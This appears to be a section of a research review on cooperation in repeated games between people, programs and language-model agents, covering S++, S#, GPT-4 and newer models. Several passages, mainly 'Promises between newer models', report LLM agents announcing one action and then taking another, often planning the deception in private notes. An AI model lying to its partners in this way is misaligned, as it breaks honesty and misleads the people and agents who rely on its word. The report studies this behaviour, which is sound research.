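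In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues had 58 people play four games of 50 to 57 rounds each. The players, nearly all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, saw all the payoffs but didn't know when a game would end or whether their partner was a person or a program. They earned between 5 and 15 dollars, depending on their results. The table shows the stakes in three of the games.

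| Game | Payoffs in a one-round equilibrium | Payoff to each from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.20 each | 0.60 |
| Chicken | 1.00 for one player, 0.33 for the other | 0.84 |
| Shapley's game | 0.33 each | 0.50 on average, by taking turns to win |

In this prisoner's dilemma, trigger policies can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.5. Theory therefore allowed cooperation in such a long game but didn't predict it, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

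The experiment compared two main programs. The older one, model-based reinforcement learning, predicts the partner's next move from the last round and works out its best response. The newer one, S++, chooses among ready-made equilibrium strategies and drops those that look unlikely to earn enough. When each played a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, the older program settled on mutual defection, while S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. With human partners, S++ earned about as much overall as people did, and the older program earned less. Pairs of people often failed to find a compromise that would have benefited both. The study reports payoffs but not cooperation rates.

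In later experiments with four repeated games, people and S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Researchers then built S#, a version of S++ that can send and respond to simple messages at the start of each round. In three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. The last study used three games and hid the partner's identity. Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

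These messages weren't binding, and every equilibrium of the game without messages is still an equilibrium with them, because players can ignore each other's messages. But messages can help players settle on one of many equilibria, which is probably why they worked here. S# usually did what it had proposed, while many people broke some of their promises. Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people.

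### When people know that their partner is a machine

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. *Behavioral economics for AI-augmented scenarios* (Tuloisela, 2024), a student literature review, cites Karpus and colleagues (2021) for the finding that people exploit benevolent AI for selfish gain. People therefore behave more like the players of standard theory when they face a machine, since a player who cared only about their own payoff would exploit any partner that cooperated unconditionally, human or not. Tuloisela adds that people are more considerate if they know that another person will receive the machine's winnings.

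*The art of compensation* (2024) cites a review that came to a similar conclusion from more than 90 experiments with computerised players. The paper also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to avoid a shared loss, and three members of each mixed group were AI agents with a record of success. The mixed groups succeeded no more often than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more, which suggests that they left more of the work of avoiding the loss to the agents.

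However, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) finds that people's tendency to exploit cooperative machines differs between cultures. A designer therefore can't assume that users everywhere will behave like the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' model, who take advantage of cautious cars.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help the human, selfish agents served only themselves, and fair agents balanced the human's interests with their own, slightly favoring their own.

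Nobody met the same partner twice, so a player who cared only about money should have defected in every round. Yet people cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, even when they knew the agents were machines. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents (by 0.52 standard deviations) and selfish ones (by 0.97).

Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, while cooperative agents consistently kept them. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve relating people's cooperation to the share of promises that agents broke. Its coefficients imply that cooperation peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises and is lowest at about 90%. They note that their findings are correlations. The three kinds of agent also differed in other ways, so the curve does not justify building an agent that lies.

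The experiment also can't show whether trust builds with one partner. Every agent a participant met had the same persona, so participants could learn what to expect from that kind of agent, as in the models of large populations.

### GPT-4 in repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of language models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 and four other models played more than 1,200 ten-round games against one another, and the researchers then examined GPT-4 in two games with simple programmed partners.

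In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0. When GPT-4 played a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all later ones, it never cooperated with that partner again. Since the number of rounds was known, standard theory predicts defection from the start, but GPT-4 cooperated until the other player defected. It therefore behaved as if it were following a trigger policy that responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round.

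If GPT-4 were responding to the value of future cooperation, it would cooperate more when another round is more likely. With these payoffs, trigger policies can sustain cooperation once the probability of another round is at least 0.4. People often cooperate more when the future matters more. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 reacted to its partner's earlier moves but not to this probability, and that it didn't change its behaviour in the last round of a fixed-length game.

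In the second game, the two players scored only if they chose the same option. Each option gave 10 points to the player who preferred it and 7 to the other. One partner alternated between the options, as people often do. GPT-4 always chose its own favourite and scored 50 points over ten rounds. Alternating too would have scored 85. GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves correctly from the fifth round, and it began to alternate when it had to state a prediction before choosing, so its original failure was in not using its predictions.

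Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of each game with GPT-4. Some played with the standard version and others with the version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. In the coordination game, people coordinated more often with the second version and scored significantly higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the second version, but people's scores did not differ significantly.

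### Promises between newer models

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6. Five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, saw the other announcements and then acted. After seeing the results, it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and it received these ratings in the next round.

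The same model could keep most of its promises in one game and break nearly all of them in another. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the diner's dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in weakest link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Claude broke none in weakest link but 61.9% in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games.

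In the conditions with the most broken promises, agents had already described the deception in their private plans more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues warn that these plans are generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The prompt told agents to maximise their outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

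Reputation should make visible lies less useful over time, and in some games lying did decline. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents playing together all lied in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In a public goods game, where players pay into a shared fund, both GPT and Claude went from lying almost every time to lying 10% of the time or less. But GPT agents kept lying at least 90% of the time in the diner's dilemma, and they lied more as the volunteering game went on.

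A high rate of broken promises doesn't necessarily mean harm. In the diner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. A lone agent that orders the expensive meal gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8. Whatever the others do, an agent gets 3.8 more by ordering the expensive meal. Groups of GPT agents and Llama agents both broke more than 96% of their promises. The GPT agents all ordered the expensive meal and got 2.00. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal, then nearly always ordered the cheap one and got 2.99.

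Harm did occur when Llama played with other models. The next table shows average payoffs when one agent announced first and then played with four agents of another kind.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The payoffs imply that the other agents always ordered the expensive meal, while Llama ordered the cheap one about 31% of the time among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents. Llama tended to cooperate when the others announced that they would. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, so Llama didn't learn to protect itself. The models differed much less in the other games.

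When Claude and GPT played together, about 90% of their announcements in the first round were lies. By the fourth, they truthfully announced the expensive meal, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 towards 4. But they ordered the expensive meal in every round, and their payoffs never changed. They became more predictable without becoming more cooperative, so a safety assessment shouldn't treat rising trust as evidence of better conduct.

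### Language models as user, developer and regulator

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave language models the roles of user, developer and regulator. In each game, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three. The user gets a payoff of 4 from using safe AI and 0 from refusing to use AI. Using unsafe AI gives the user 0.8 in one version and −0.4 in another. Making AI safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. Being strict lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5 or 5, but the regulator earns a reward for catching an unsafe developer.

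When unsafe AI is worth 0.8, using AI has a higher payoff than refusing it, whatever the developer and regulator do. GPT-4o still tended to refuse in one-round games with expensive regulation, so it wasn't simply maximising the payoffs in its prompt, whatever it expected the other players to do. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that real-world attitudes in the training data influenced its choices.

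The two models also responded in opposite ways when users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. In one-round games, this made GPT-4o's players more trusting and compliant, while Mistral's users mostly refused and its developers and regulators defected. In ten-round games, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first and then less over time, while Mistral's players cooperated less at first but recovered after a few rounds. The effect of repetition therefore depended on the model, although theory suggests that repetition should help good conduct. This makes such simulations weak evidence about how real users and firms would respond to regulation.

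### Simulated people who dislike losses

Most of the models in this report assume that people maximise their average payoff. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments, instead says that people judge a payoff x against a reference point r, the outcome they consider normal. With the usual settings, its value to them is

(x − r)^0.88 if x is at least r, and −2.25 × (r − x)^0.88 if x is below r.

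People give 2.25 times as much weight to a loss of 1 as to a gain of 1. They also give too much weight to small probabilities, so a 10% chance of a gain counts as about 19%.

In the checking game, prospect theory lowers the rate of carelessness at which a user with a reference point of 0 starts to prefer checking from 12.5% to about 1.2%, because a careless output counts as a loss. If a long run of good outputs has raised her reference point to 4, the cost of checking also counts as a loss, and the threshold rises to about 13.5%. So a modeller who adds loss aversion has to find out what users consider normal.

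*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) paired simulated humans of this kind with payoff-maximising AI learners in seven games. Some simulated humans learned from experience, and others knew the payoff table from the start. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, far longer than any person would play.

Nearly all pairs ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, as standard theory predicts for a single round. In a coordination game where each player preferred a different outcome, the learning human gave in about 90% of the time in some cases and never got its preferred outcome. In chicken and a zero-sum guessing game, neither the human nor the AI had a clear advantage.

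When two of the simulated knowledgeable humans played a version of chicken, they crashed every time and got −10 each. They crashed because each chose the action that would be best if the other then gave its best response. Both acted as Stackelberg leaders, and neither acted as a follower. Loss aversion doesn't explain the crashes, since two payoff-maximising players with the same rule would also crash. Waldner and colleagues say their simulations aren't meant to predict how people and AI will behave.

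### How far the results carry over

Small changes to a prompt can alter a language model's play. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports that the cover story influenced GPT-4's choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In a story about friends, one reason GPT-4 gave for cooperating was that it would have no second round in which to repair its reputation. Akata and colleagues varied the order of the options, their labels and the units of payoff, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. But when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. Developers should therefore repeat these tests with the exact model and instructions they plan to release.

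The payoffs are also a weak substitute for real incentives. A language model receives them as numbers in a prompt, and a deployed assistant rarely receives a payoff table at all. People in these experiments played for small amounts of real money, such as a bonus of at most two pounds in Akata and colleagues' study. Someone who would risk losing that bonus may be much more careful with a medical decision.

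### Which predictions have support

The evidence differs between people and language models.

| Prediction | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain | Supported | Supported, with large differences between models |
| A more likely future increases cooperation | Supported | GPT-4 didn't respond |
| Players exploit a partner that always cooperates | Partly supported, and varies by country | GPT-4 cooperated until its partner defected |
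| Players choose an action that pays best whatever others do | Often fails | Depends on the model and game |
| Visible lies become less common | Not tested with AI partners here | True in some games, false in others |

Chasnov and colleagues' experiments with people on small tasks support the prediction that a machine's speed and policy can change where play settles.

The predictions about checking remain largely untested. In all the experiments in this section, players learned what their partners had done without paying for the information. The experiments therefore can't show whether people check less as they come to trust a developer, or whether more expensive checks make developers more careless. They also don't test whether users and developers go through the cycles and sudden collapses that the learning models predict. In a useful next experiment, people would play the checking game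 for real money over several hundred rounds, and then the price of a check would double.
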